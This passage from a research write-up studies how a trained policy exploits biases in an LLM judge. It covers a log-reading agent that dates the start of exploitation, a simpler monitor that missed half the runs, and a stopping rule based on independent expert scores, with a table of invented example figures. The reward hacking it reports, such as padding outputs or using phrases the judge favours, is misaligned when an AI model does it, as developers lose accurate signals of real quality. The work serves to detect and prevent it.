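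Two alternatives that use fewer resources did worse than the ordinary judge. The policy exploited pairwise comparisons faster than single scores, and asking the solver for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. These results come from mathematics problems with a single correct answer. Persuasive but wrong objections may be harder to reject when the task is a matter of opinion.

### Finding the start of exploitation in the logs

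Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for signs of exploitation in training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and judge's scores at each step, but not the unbiased score or the feature that earns a bonus. It compares early and late outputs, hypothesises about what the policy is exploiting, measures how often that feature appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

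To check the agent, the researchers defined exploitation as starting when there was a gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the shortcut also appeared in a substantial share of the highest-scoring outputs. They tried gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15 to 30%, which gave a range of possible starting steps for each run.

In the six CHERRL runs with exploitation, the best version of the agent placed the start of the exploitation inside this range four times and five or six steps too early twice. A simpler monitor that read a few outputs at fixed intervals missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. The agent cost about five cents per run.

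This test is easier than the one a developer would face. Each run had one large, artificial bias, and the agent worked on complete logs, so it could examine the finished exploit before looking for its beginning. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test could not measure false alarms. The agent was less reliable at explaining exploits than at finding when they began. In a run where the judge rewarded blessing phrases, for example, the agent identified the exploit as padding with comments about the answer. An alert is therefore a good reason to read the outputs but not enough to decide how to fix the judge.

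### A stopping rule

Because of overoptimisation, the judge's own score can't show when to stop. PROCTOR stops when the training pass rate has not improved for three iterations, which saves money but doesn't protect against exploitation. A safer rule compares the judge's score with a measure that doesn't depend on the judge:

1. Before the run, set aside about 200 examples for monitoring. Neither the editor nor the usual selection step may use them. Arrange for hidden tests or experts to score the answers.
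2. Score the starting version on these examples with both the judge and the independent measure. Save this version, and repeat the scoring every few iterations.
3. Replace the saved version only if the new one's independent score is higher by more than two standard errors.
4. Stop after two checks in a row without a replacement, and return the saved version. If the judge's score rose during those checks, read the highest-scoring outputs to find out what it rewarded.

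The figures below are invented. They show the share of 200 answers that the judge and a group of experts would pass:

| Iteration | Judge | Experts | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 55% | 5 | Save the starting prompt |
| 5 | 70% | 64% | 6 | Save the new prompt |
| 10 | 77% | 69% | 8 | Save the new prompt |
| 15 | 82% | 70% | 12 | Keep the prompt from iteration 10 |
| 20 | 87% | 68% | 19 | Stop and return the prompt from iteration 10 |
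| 25 (if the run had continued) | 91% | 63% | 28 | n/a |

If a tenth of the answers change between pass and fail from one version to another, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1 / 200), or about 2.2 points. A new prompt therefore has to beat the saved one by two standard errors, or about 4.5 points. The prompts at iterations 5 and 10 do. The one at iteration 15 is one point better, which could easily be chance, and the one at iteration 20 is one point worse. Meanwhile, the judge's score has risen by ten points. PROCTOR's rule would not have stopped this run, because the judge's score never levels off.

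The initial five-point gap is harmless, like any constant bias. The warning sign is that the gap grows while the experts see no improvement. If both scores level off, the loop has probably run out of improvements, and the rule stops it for that reason instead.

The experts have to score 1,000 answers by iteration 20. Using only 50 examples would cut this to a quarter, but the required margin would rise to about nine points. With roughly the same scores, the loop would then stop at iteration 15 and return the prompt from iteration 5, losing five points of real improvement. The rule can also stop the loop too early when improvement is slow but steady. If the score rises by only two points between checks, it gains four over two checks, which is still below the margin. Checking less often helps in that case.

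When training weights, the developer saves copies of the weights instead of prompts. In either case, the final figure should come from a separate audit set, because the developer used the monitoring examples to choose which version to keep.
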